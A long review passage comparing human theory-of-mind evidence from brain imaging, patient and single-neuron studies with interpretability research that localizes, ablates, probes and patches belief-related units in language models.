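### Why stronger activity does not settle the question

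The right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) could be more active for beliefs and still be necessary for questions about photographs or signs, just as a car needs its engine on flat roads even though the engine works harder uphill.

Saxe and Kanwisher's conclusion that the TPJ "did not respond" to photograph stories is hard to reconcile with some of their own figures. Seven people took part in both of their experiments, so the researchers could use the stories from the first to find each person's TPJ and then measure its response to the stories in the second. The signal rose 1.6 percent above its resting level for belief stories and 0.7 percent for photograph stories. The smaller response may have been essential for answering the photograph questions, or incidental. Researchers cannot tell which from a scan, for the same reason that they cannot tell from a probe whether a language model uses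 the information the probe detects.

Young (2010) notes that a region in the right TPJ also becomes more active when people's attention shifts to something unexpected, such as a rare target. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell argues from this kind of overlap that the region has no special role in understanding beliefs. On this view, a belief story might produce more activity because it makes the reader redirect attention, say from the van at the town hall back to the lake.

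Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, reply to Mitchell that separate parts of the right TPJ handle theory of mind and shifts of attention. Averaging over many people can blur such a boundary, because its position varies from one brain to the next. Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2025), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, avoided this by scanning ten people for about eight hours each and mapping each brain separately. They concentrated on the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe. One network for planning and control covered 36 percent of this area in the average map, compared with 25 percent in the typical individual. A theory-of-mind task activated separate patches next to the control networks. The study also found many networks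 packed closely together in the TPJ, which makes the reply to Mitchell more plausible, although it did not test shifts of attention there.

### Patients with brain injuries

*Theory of mind neural basis*, an encyclopedia entry (Saxe, 2009), reports that studies of brain injuries and of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic field to interfere with a brain region from outside the skull, implicate the same regions as brain scans do. Because these studies examine what happens when a region is not working properly, they are evidence that people need these regions to reason about beliefs. Showing that people need them only for beliefs requires a matched test that does not involve beliefs.

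In 2007, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave eleven patients non-verbal tests that met this condition, and the patients' results on beliefs and photographs were strikingly similar. This is only moderate evidence against a separate mechanism. Injuries are often much larger than the patches in Ladwig and colleagues' maps, so one injury can easily damage two neighbouring mechanisms. With only eleven patients, perhaps none had damage in the right place. And because the comparison was with photographs, a patient who did badly on both tests could have had a more general problem, such as trouble remembering where the object used to be.

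### Faster answers about beliefs

If people have a mechanism for beliefs, they might answer questions about beliefs faster than equivalent questions about public representations. Cohen and German reported this advantage in 2010, and Cohen, Sasaki and German found it again in 2015 with the videos of the purse and the note. Participants judged what the woman thought faster than what her note showed, but only when the officemate had moved the purse. There was no reliable difference when the purse had stayed in place, so sentences beginning "she thinks" are not simply quicker to read. Together, the two papers compared beliefs with notes, maps and arrows, using about 70 participants per study, and the differences were typically medium or large.

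Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, suspected that wording might still have an effect, since adults have far more practice with sentences about what people mistakenly think than with sentences about what notes mistakenly show. They therefore replaced the sentences with icons. In their videos, a woman puts a gift in one of two drawers and photographs it. A man later takes the gift out and either puts it back or moves it to the other drawer. The participant then sees a picture of either a woman or a camera, and presses the key for the drawer where the woman believes the gift is or for the drawer in the photograph, respectively. The correct key is the same in both cases.

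Across four experiments, 136 participants took an average of 1,035 milliseconds to answer about a false belief and 1,098 about an outdated photograph. The 63-millisecond difference is reliable but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was statistically significant in only two of the experiments and almost exactly zero in one of the others. When the gift had not moved, the averages were 936 milliseconds for beliefs and 931 for photographs, so faster recognition of the picture of the woman does not explain the difference.

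An earlier experiment by Samuel and others with the same videos found a much larger difference of 171 milliseconds. Participants in that experiment also had to hold a sequence of numbers or a visual pattern in mind. This extra work may slow people down most on whatever they have practised least, which would be the photographs. Samuel and colleagues think practice could explain the smaller difference too. There was no difference when the gift stayed put, which seems to count against this explanation, but those questions may have been so easy that everyone was already answering about as fast as they could.

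Even if practice is the whole explanation, the two kinds of question must differ in some way that practice can affect. But people could still use mostly the same processing for both. They might work out where the gift used to be in the same way and only be slower to connect a camera icon with that location. Their reaction times would then look much the same as if they had a separate mechanism for beliefs.

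### Single neurons

Each point in an fMRI image averages over a very large number of neurons, so two separate populations in the same place would look like one region with two functions. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, could record from individual neurons because some patients are awake while surgeons implant electrodes to treat tremor and other movement disorders. They recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 patients. This region is in the upper part of the frontal lobe, not in the TPJ.

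The patients listened to short stories and answered questions about them. In one story, "you and Tom" see a jar on a table, you move it to the cupboard after Tom leaves, and the patient is asked where Tom thinks it is. In the physical control, you photograph the jar before moving it, and the patient is asked where it is in the picture. Forty-two neurons fired differently for questions about beliefs than for questions about physical representations such as the photograph. Forty-nine fired differently for false beliefs than for true ones. A simple classifier using the combined activity of these 49 neurons correctly identified whether the patient was considering a true or false belief in 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

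These neurons might have been responding to any mismatch between an earlier situation and the current one. Jamali and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on false and true beliefs and tested it on physical representations, such as photographs that were or were not out of date. Its accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent. In another control, Tom watches through the window as the jar moves, so his belief is true even though the jar is no longer where he left it. The neurons distinguished these cases from false beliefs about as well as before, so they were not simply responding to the jar's movement.

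In four other patients, 30 of 112 neurons distinguished other people's false beliefs from their true ones. A classifier trained on these neurons' activity performed at chance when the patients imagined having false and true beliefs themselves. A general process for beliefs would presumably apply to one's own beliefs too, so these neurons may be specific to other people's points of view.

Of the 49 belief neurons, 11 (22 percent) also distinguished false from true physical representations, such as outdated photographs. Jamali and colleagues emphasise how small this number is, but the proportion among all the recorded neurons was also 22 percent (46 of 212). We would expect this overlap if the two kinds of information were spread independently over the same population, so it is not evidence of a group of cells reserved for beliefs. The classifier's failure to transfer is more informative, because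 it shows that these neurons did not represent the two kinds of mismatch in the same way.

The classifier is a probe, so its success does not show that the patients needed these neurons to answer. Its accuracy was 72 percent when they answered correctly and 56 percent when they answered wrongly, which suggests a connection with performance but could have other causes. Jamali and colleagues also used no false signs, so the neurons might respond to any misrepresentation of the present. The recordings cannot directly explain the imaging results either, because the electrodes turned out to be mostly behind the frontal areas that scans associate with theory of mind.

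### How the adult evidence compares with the child evidence

The left TPJ responds similarly to beliefs and signs, which fits research showing that children find the two about equally hard. The right TPJ responds differently to beliefs than to signs, and adults also answer faster about beliefs than about arrows and notes. No comparable difference has been found in children. Autistic children and adult homesigners can pass photograph tests while failing belief tests, but the patients did about equally well or badly on both.

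Adults' brains may be specialised for thinking about mental states in a way that four-year-olds' brains are not. Gweon, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2012), in *Theory of Mind Performance in Children Correlates With Functional Specialization*, played stories to 20 children aged 5 to 11 and to 8 adults. Stories about mental states activated the same regions in both groups, but the temporoparietal junction responded more selectively to mental states in older children than in younger ones. Most of this change comes after children start to pass false-belief tests, so they do not seem to need the adult degree of specialisation to understand that someone is mistaken. The specialisation could come from years of thinking about other people or from a mechanism that matures slowly.

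The adult evidence also weakens the argument from autism. Leslie's account implies that autistic people's belief mechanism does not work normally, so if the localizer finds that mechanism, autistic adults should show unusual activity in it. *Similar brain activation during false belief tasks in a large sample* (2013) compared adults with and without autism and found similar activity in both groups. But the two groups may still reason differently, and adults who can do the task in a scanner may not resemble the children who failed Leslie's tests.

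Cohen and colleagues have suggested that people might have a mechanism for beliefs but also use it, less efficiently, for notes, signs and other public representations. This would explain why adults are slower to answer about notes, why the patients showed no difficulty confined to beliefs, and why practice with beliefs improved children's answers about labels. But if people also depend on the mechanism for notes, damaging it should impair their answers about both notes and beliefs. An experimenter would then find it very hard to distinguish this mechanism from a general one that people happen to use mostly for beliefs.

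## Brain-imaging stories given to language models

The belief and photograph stories that neuroscientists wrote for brain-imaging studies are short texts, so language models can read them too. Researchers have asked models the same questions that people answered. They have also used the stories as a localizer, which selects parts of a model by comparing its activity on the two kinds of story. They can then switch off those parts and test whether the model still answers questions about beliefs correctly.

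### Answering questions about the stories

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, adapted 16 belief stories and 16 photograph stories from Dodell-Feder and colleagues' set. In one belief story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister later leaves them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are under the dress. In one photograph story, an apple blows off a tree while a photograph of it is being developed. A group of 125 adults scored 87 percent on the belief stories and 86 percent on the photograph stories.

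The four models were OpenAI's most recent in April 2023, and each answered every question 20 times. They first answered without help. In the most helpful of the other conditions, the prompt contained two worked examples with the reasoning written out, followed by the instruction to think step by step. The scores without help are the final scores minus the gains that Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey report.

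| Belief stories (% correct) | Without help | With worked examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | 68 | No improvement |
| Davinci-3 | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 100 |

The paper plots the photograph scores without stating the figures. They rose with each newer model, from Davinci-2 to GPT-4, while belief scores fell across the three models before GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low belief score is better evidence of caution than of difficulty with beliefs, because it lost most of its marks by replying that the story did not contain enough information, which usually counted as a wrong answer. The opposite trends are therefore weak evidence that later training improved the models' understanding of photographs but damaged their understanding of beliefs.

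The 320 answers per model are also much weaker evidence than 320 separate stories would give, because repeating the questions added little. Davinci-3 got six of the belief stories wrong on all 20 attempts and, judging by its overall score, got the other ten right almost every time. GPT-4's mistakes came almost entirely from four stories, and the eight-point gap between it and people amounts to little more than one story. One of those four is about Pam, who is at work on a day so warm that the tulips in her garden suddenly bloom. The tulips by her office have not opened. Whether Pam assumes that hers have bloomed depends on how much she would infer from the weather, so a wrong answer is not clearly a failure to understand beliefs.

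Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey then gave GPT-4 and Davinci-3 worked examples about photographs and retested them on the belief stories they had got wrong. Both models improved, although the examples weren't about what anyone thought. The children in Slaughter's study, by contrast, didn't get better at belief questions after practicing with photographs. The comparison is loose, because two examples in a prompt don't teach a model a new ability and probably just lead it to write out its reasoning. Still, if photograph examples can correct mistakes about beliefs, the models must already have had most of the ability needed to answer the belief questions.

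The belief questions may have required more inference than the photograph questions. One photograph story states that satellite pictures show an island "as it was before the eruption", and the question is whether the pictures show lava. Sarah's story never states what she assumes. To test whether inference was the difficulty, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey wrote eight stories that require an inference but involve no false belief, such as one in which a dog eats the dough while Anna is out buying sugar for her cookies. The three older models ranked in the same order as on the belief stories, and GPT-4 answered every question correctly. This was a preliminary test with very few stories, but it suggests that the older models had trouble with unstated facts in general.

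### How to use a localizer on a model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the localizer from neuroscience. They gave the model one story at a time and recorded its internal state after every layer. A unit is one position in a token's list of numbers after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 units. They averaged each unit's values over all the tokens in a story to get one value per story.

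A t-test then compares each unit's values on the belief stories with its values on the photograph stories:

$$t = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{p}}{\sqrt{s_b^2/n_b + s_p^2/n_p}}$$

Here *b̄* and *p̄* are the unit's average activity on belief and photograph stories, *s*² is the variance of its activity within each set, and *n* is the number of stories. A high *t* means the unit is reliably more active on belief stories. A *t* near zero means no reliable difference, and a strongly negative *t* means the unit is more active on photograph stories. The researcher ranks the units by *t*, sets the activity of the top 1 percent to zero and tests the model again. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen units shows how much harm any loss of that size would do.

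Using more stories makes it much easier to tell a unit's real preference for belief stories from chance. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each set. Its *t* is 2.2 with ten stories of each kind and 7.1 with a hundred. If no unit in the model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1 percent would still score above 2.55 by chance with ten of each. The top 1 percent can therefore look like a set of belief units even if the model has none, and units that score high by chance can outrank one with a real but moderate preference.

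AlKhamissi and colleagues first looked for language units by comparing how units responded to 240 sentences and to 240 strings of made-up words. Switching off the top 1 percent of units badly damaged language in all ten models they tested. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when they switched off the same number of random units instead.

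The belief localizer, which used only ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, gave mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. Removing the belief units hurt performance more than removing random units in only four of the ten models. The effect in those four was highly significant, but the significance test covered only the models that showed the effect, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

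### Ten stories of each kind

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 billion and 90 billion weights. The belief localizer again used ten stories of each kind. A second localizer, for demanding thought in general, compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 to 100 sums using numbers between 1 and 20.

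For each localizer, Jamaa and colleagues switched off the top 1 percent of units, the bottom 1 percent, or a random 1 percent, with 15 random draws per model. They then tested the 11 language models on false-belief questions from three benchmarks: 231 from ToMi, 686 from OpenToM, which has longer and more natural stories, and 642 from FANToM, in which characters join and leave a conversation. (The vision-language models took only mathematics and visual reasoning tests, so they provide no evidence about beliefs.)

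Removing the top belief units did not lower scores on any of the three benchmarks significantly more than removing the bottom units or random ones. The arithmetic localizer did no better. On a large set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom arithmetic units lowered scores significantly more than removing the top ones.

Jamaa and colleagues then switched off the top arithmetic units, which had been chosen for their response to large numbers. This lowered scores on all three belief benchmarks more than switching off the top belief units did, which makes it doubtful that the belief localizer found a mechanism for beliefs.

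The arithmetic result could have less interesting explanations. The arithmetic localizer had ten times as many items, so it may have selected units that differ more reliably. Those units may also be important for nearly everything the models do. Jamaa and colleagues did not test the damaged models on ordinary language, which would have revealed such general harm. The models also had to answer with the letter of the correct option, so a model that could still interpret the story correctly but could no longer follow the format would have lost marks.

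The bottom units, which Jamaa and colleagues treat as the least involved in the task, are the ones with the lowest *t*. The lowest values will normally be strongly negative, meaning that these units respond more to photograph stories than to belief stories. The comparison of top with bottom therefore shows that units that respond more to belief stories were no more important for answering belief questions than units that respond more to photograph stories. This is a more specific result than a failed control. With only 11 models, though, the test could easily have missed a small difference.

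### A hundred new stories of each kind

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) suspected that ten stories were too few. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each of 14 conditions, following examples from earlier brain-imaging studies. They mainly wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind as for pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony).

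One of the four story sets is the closest to the original localizer. Its target stories are about false beliefs and desires. Its control stories come in four kinds: outdated photographs and similar records, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and accounts of a physical event with a hidden cause, such as a bottle that shatters in a freezer. The last kind helps with the problem in the 2023 study because it requires inferring something unstated that doesn't involve a mind.

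The photograph category thus makes up only a quarter of the controls in this set, and some of its stories are not about photographs. In one, a transit agency changes the time of a bus after printing the schedule, and old copies stay in circulation. A schedule is supposed to give current times, so the old copies are false in the same way as a false sign or note. Mixing such stories with true photographs makes the control stricter in one respect, but it also prevents the localizer from separating outdated records from false ones.

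Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activity at the last token before the answer instead of averaging over the whole story. They kept only units whose activity differed significantly between conditions, up to 1 percent of the model. For comparison, they switched off an equal number of units with differences close to zero. They also tried a stricter selection that scores each unit by its lowest *t* across all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. When they chose units using 90 percent of the stories and tested them on the rest, the ordinary selection for the belief and desire set generalized in at least eight of ten splits. The stricter selections were less stable.

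The ablations covered 20 models from four families. Across the eight selection methods, ablating the chosen units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tests slightly more than ablating neutral units did. The table gives regression estimates of the drop, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Larger numbers mean a larger drop.

| Stories used to select the units | Drop on theory-of-mind tests | Drop beyond that from neutral units | Drop on language tests |
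|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight selections | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Beliefs and desires, stricter selection | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| Economic games | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
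| Moral intentions | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |

Regressions of this type normally give estimates in log-odds, not percentage points. On that scale, a drop of 0.25 would take a model from 75 percent correct to about 70. Losing neutral units alone would take it to about 71, so on average most of the harm had nothing to do with the localizer. The belief and desire stories were much better at selecting units that mattered. Losing those units would take the same model to about 68 percent, compared with 74 for neutral units.

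The economic games produced the largest effect and are also the best matched. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes Nora is doing, and the control question is how much money Ben ends up with. Because both questions are about the same story, the selected units cannot simply be responding to its characters or events. Cohen and colleagues used the same footage for beliefs and notes for this reason. But the control question is about a fact rather than a false representation, and removing these units also impaired ordinary language ability.

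Ablating the belief and desire units had no clear effect on language, but this is weak evidence that the units are specific to reasoning about minds. The interval for language runs from a slight improvement to a drop of 0.50, which is larger than the estimated drop on theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues also could not show that the ablation, averaged over all the selections, harmed pragmatics more than language. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

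The more serious problem comes from entity tracking, a task that doesn't involve minds, which Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested in 13 of the models. The model reads a description of several numbered boxes and has to state what one of them contains. For most of the localizers, including the one for beliefs and desires, losing the selected units harmed entity tracking more than it harmed theory of mind or pragmatics. The effect on analogies, such as choosing a word that relates to "bird" as "jacket" relates to "clothing", was smaller or less consistent. The units therefore matter more for some kinds of reasoning than for others. They seem to matter for keeping track of where things are, which a reader of Ana's story has to do before working out what Ana thinks.

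The localizer may not completely cancel out this kind of tracking, even though photograph stories require it too. In a typical belief story, the reader has to follow who was present as well as where the object went, while many control stories have only one or two facts to remember.

### Why the studies disagree

The number of stories probably explains part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it. Tsvilodub and colleagues also pooled the stories from all four sets, 1,400 in total, and the units they selected this way mattered no more to theory of mind than neutral units did (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.08). A localizer evidently needs the right comparison as well as enough stories. None of these studies varied the number of stories while keeping everything else the same, though that would be easy to do.

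The two groups also chose their units differently. Jamaa and colleagues took the units with the highest *t*. Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by the size of the difference in either direction, so their selection can include units that respond more to the control stories. If only units at the two extremes are useful for following a story, comparing the top with the bottom, as Jamaa and colleagues did, would show no difference, while comparing both extremes with the middle would show one. This would not explain why the top units in Jamaa and colleagues' study mattered no more than random ones, although a random selection also includes some units from the extremes.

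The benchmarks differed even more. Jamaa and colleagues' three belief benchmarks all tested false beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a wider range of tests, including ones on emotions, tactless remarks and relationships between people, and kept only those on which the intact model beat chance. Only 6 of their 20 models did so on ToMi, the benchmark that all three localizer studies share. Much of Tsvilodub and colleagues' result therefore concerns social understanding in general. They also compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, so a damaged model did not have to produce an answer letter.

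The two conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' study, the advantage over neutral units averages about one percentage point across all selections, and a comparison across 11 models would usually miss an effect of that size. The belief and desire stories alone gave a clearer result, which remains the best evidence that a localizer can find units that matter for theory of mind.

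Localizers select units by their activity, and, as with brain scans, an active unit need not affect the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons in the feed-forward parts of models by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition and how Ali feels after losing it. Each neuron's score is

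$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activity on each version, and the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and the answer depends on it. This approximates activation patching for every neuron at once.

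Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights. They then disrupted the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task while the model did a different task, by giving them the activity they would have had on the other version of the question. Disrupting the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percent and on tasks about language, formal reasoning or the physical world by 2.0 percent. This is a clearer separation than the belief localizers produced, although disrupting neurons for a task in one of the other three domains lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by more, between 16 and 32 percent. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero, so the way of disabling the neurons doesn't explain the clearer separation.

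The social tasks in this study cover much more than false belief. Two of the nine concern beliefs and goals, and the rest concern emotions, relationships and norms. The physical tasks include questions such as whether an iron chain will sink. Neither group includes a photograph, sign or note that misrepresents the facts, so the neurons could be specialised for social reasoning and still process false beliefs and false notes in the same way.

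None of these studies reports how well a damaged model can say what an outdated photograph shows. The omission is strange for the localizers, which use photograph stories to choose the units. Without those scores, even a large and reliable drop on belief tests would not establish a dissociation.

### Weights that matter for belief tests

A related approach is to look for important weights instead of active units. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) describes a method for finding a very sparse pattern of weights to which a model's performance on theory-of-mind tests is especially sensitive. These weights also affected how well the models located information in their contexts and understood language, and the size of the effect depended on the model's architecture.

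The harm to language could explain the harm to theory of mind. To answer a question about Ana, a model has to find the sentence in which she puts the keys in the drawer, connect "she" with Ana, and notice that her brother moved the keys after she left. A model that can no longer do this will fail the false-belief test, but it will also have trouble with a story about a photograph, and perhaps with any story that depends on the order of events. The same problem can arise when researchers prune weights to reduce sycophancy, since a model that is worse at understanding a user's remark may also be less likely to agree with it.

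## How a model finds a character's belief, and whether a photograph uses the same route

A localizer can identify units that matter for questions about beliefs without showing what those units do. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) instead traced how a model processes a belief, from the words of the story to the answer. They found that the model tags each character, object and state by its order of appearance and later uses these tags to look up the answer.

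### One story, step by step

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, a character has a belief about a container only after filling it or seeing someone fill it, and otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model processes the story, it tags Bob and Carla as the first and second characters, the bottle and the cup as the first and second objects, and beer and coffee as the first and second states. Prakash and colleagues call these tags ordering IDs. They don't depend on the particular word, so Ana would get Bob's tag if she came first in another story.

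The model then binds the tags together by storing copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag next to coffee's own tag at the word "coffee". This combined entry amounts to "second character, second object, second state", and the one at "beer" to "first character, first object, first state".

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. In the binding lookback, attention heads match these copies with the entry at "coffee" rather than the one at "beer", and bring back "second state". In the answer lookback, heads in later layers match "second state" with the same entry and bring back the word "coffee".

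The matching is ordinary attention. The weight that a head at token *t* gives to an earlier token *s* is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t) \cdot (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *r* is a token's internal state, *W* with either subscript is a matrix learned in training, and *d* is the length of the vectors that the head compares. Matching tags give a large dot product, so most of the weight goes to "coffee".

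The model processes the story before it reaches the question, and storing tags next to each fact prepares it for many possible questions.

### The patching evidence

In the most convincing experiment, the model gave an answer that is wrong for both prompts. The second prompt puts Carla's sentence first and uses new drinks, so Carla now fills the cup with tea. The correct answer is "coffee" for the original prompt and "tea" for the second. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the original, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

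After layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the state already contains the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it output "beer", which the second prompt doesn't mention. The second prompt's answer is the first drink in its story, and the first drink in the original story is beer. At those layers, the last token must therefore carry something like "first state" and not yet the name of a drink.

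Similar swaps located the other steps.

| Tokens patched | Layers with the effect | The model's new answer | What the tokens carry there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects | 20 to 34 | The story's other drink | The original tags |
| The two drinks | 33 to 38 | The story's other drink | The bound entries |
| Last token | 34 to 52 | The drink in the other position | The tag of the answer |
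| Last token | After 56 | The second prompt's drink | The answer itself |

The effect in the top row appeared only when the researchers held the states at the two drinks fixed. When they didn't, the answer mostly stayed the same. Their account predicts this, because changing the original tags changes both sets of copies, so the copies still match each other.

Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These two and the first model were the only 3 of the 15 they tried that scored above 80 percent both with and without information about who could see whom. They also used only stories that the models answered correctly, so the results don't explain why weaker models fail. In a longer story with three characters and three containers, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still used both lookbacks, but none of the three models answered reliably when the story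 also specified who saw what.

### When one character sees another

In the original story, Bob has no belief about the cup. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", Bob believes the cup contains coffee. But the entry at "coffee" still has Carla's tag, so a search for Bob and the cup finds no match.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model assigns a separate tag to the sentence about seeing and uses it in a third lookup, the visibility lookback, to bring in information about Carla. They tested this by patching from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which the character could not. Patching the sentence about seeing changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch was enough alone, but patching both sets of tokens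 together worked. A lookup would produce this pattern because it fails when only one of two matching tags changes.

Prakash and colleagues speculate that the visibility lookback retrieves Carla's tag, which would let the model search for Carla and the cup to work out what Bob believes. They say that stories with only two characters cannot settle whether it does.

### Which steps need a mind

The binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well if Bob and Carla were notes, one listing beer for the bottle and the other listing coffee for the cup. A model could tag the notes as first and second, bind each to its container and drink, and look up what the second note lists. Parts of this procedure have precedents in tasks that don't involve minds. Prakash and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues found ordering IDs in 2024 in a task about which box contains what, and that some of their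 own earlier research on such tasks found a step similar to the answer lookback. This overlap may help explain why removing units chosen with belief stories harmed box-tracking so much in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study.

The restaurant stories don't require the model to distinguish a belief from the facts, because Bob and Carla may lack a belief about a container but never have a false one. When Carla has a belief about the cup, the correct answer is what the cup contains. The first two lookbacks could therefore be a way of finding out what is in the cup, with the word "believe" having little effect on the answer. The rules in the prompt make this more plausible, because they reduce a belief to a record of what a character did or saw, and a security camera could keep much the same record.

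To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, a benchmark with more natural stories. They found signs of the same steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at similar layers, although they could not repeat every experiment. However, the directions in the model's internal state that carried the tags differed considerably between the two sets of stories, even though both sets were about beliefs. So if a model also used different directions for beliefs and photographs, that alone would be weak evidence of a separate mechanism for beliefs.

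The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a step specific to minds, since it depends on who saw what. But documents can also take information from elsewhere. If the restaurant's stock list automatically copies Carla's order slips, a question about the stock list requires the model to find Carla's entry, just as a question about Bob does. Nobody has tested whether the model would use the visibility lookback for the stock list too.

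### Reading a belief from a model's activity

Earlier studies used probes to look for beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used BigToM stories, such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained a probe on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true. They trained one set of probes on what Noor would believe and another on what an all-knowing reader would believe.

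In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many attention heads could detect what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting what Noor believed was in it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by shifting the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "true for Noor but false in reality".

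| Correct answers (%) | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random directions made little difference, so these heads probably affect the answers. But the last column shows that steering barely helped DeepSeek tell the two versions apart, and mostly made it more likely to give the outdated answer. A direction that means "answer with the original state" would have this effect, and would also help with a question about an old photograph.

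Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. Probes for what was true in the story reached 95 percent accuracy even in the smallest model. The character's belief was harder to decode, with about 80 percent accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60 percent in Pythia-12B, and training models to follow instructions raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so it is unlikely that the original probes had only memorised accidental patterns. Changing the prompt could lower the original probes' accuracy even when the story's meaning stayed the same.

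These results show that a model's activity contains information about what Noor believes, but not that the model stores this differently from information about what a photograph shows. A probe trained on photographs might succeed at the same heads and along the same directions. Jamali and colleagues checked for this in people by training a classifier on beliefs and testing it on photographs. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues report such a test.

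Switching off heads can fill this gap only if there is a suitable comparison. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia models, and masking them disrupts answers about what someone else believes. The paper contrasts these beliefs with personal beliefs and world knowledge, but not with what a note states.

A probe can detect a real difference that has little to do with how the model stores its answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. The researchers then searched for a few directions that, when copied from one prompt to another, would change the model's answer about Anna's belief. The same directions were 89 to 95 percent as effective at changing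 its answer about reality. So the model records that blue is only what Anna believes, but it stores the colour itself in much the same way whether the colour is believed or real.

### Beliefs and paintings

If the model stores both colours alike, it must somehow choose between them, and Steele and colleagues found that it does this at the question. Certain directions at the last token made the model give the believed colour instead of the real one, and a separate set had the opposite effect. To check that these directions select a colour instead of carrying one, the researchers took them from a prompt about a different object in a different colour. The answer always switched to the other colour in the current prompt, never to the colour from the source prompt. Prakash and colleagues similarly found that the last token first identifies the answer and only later contains the word.

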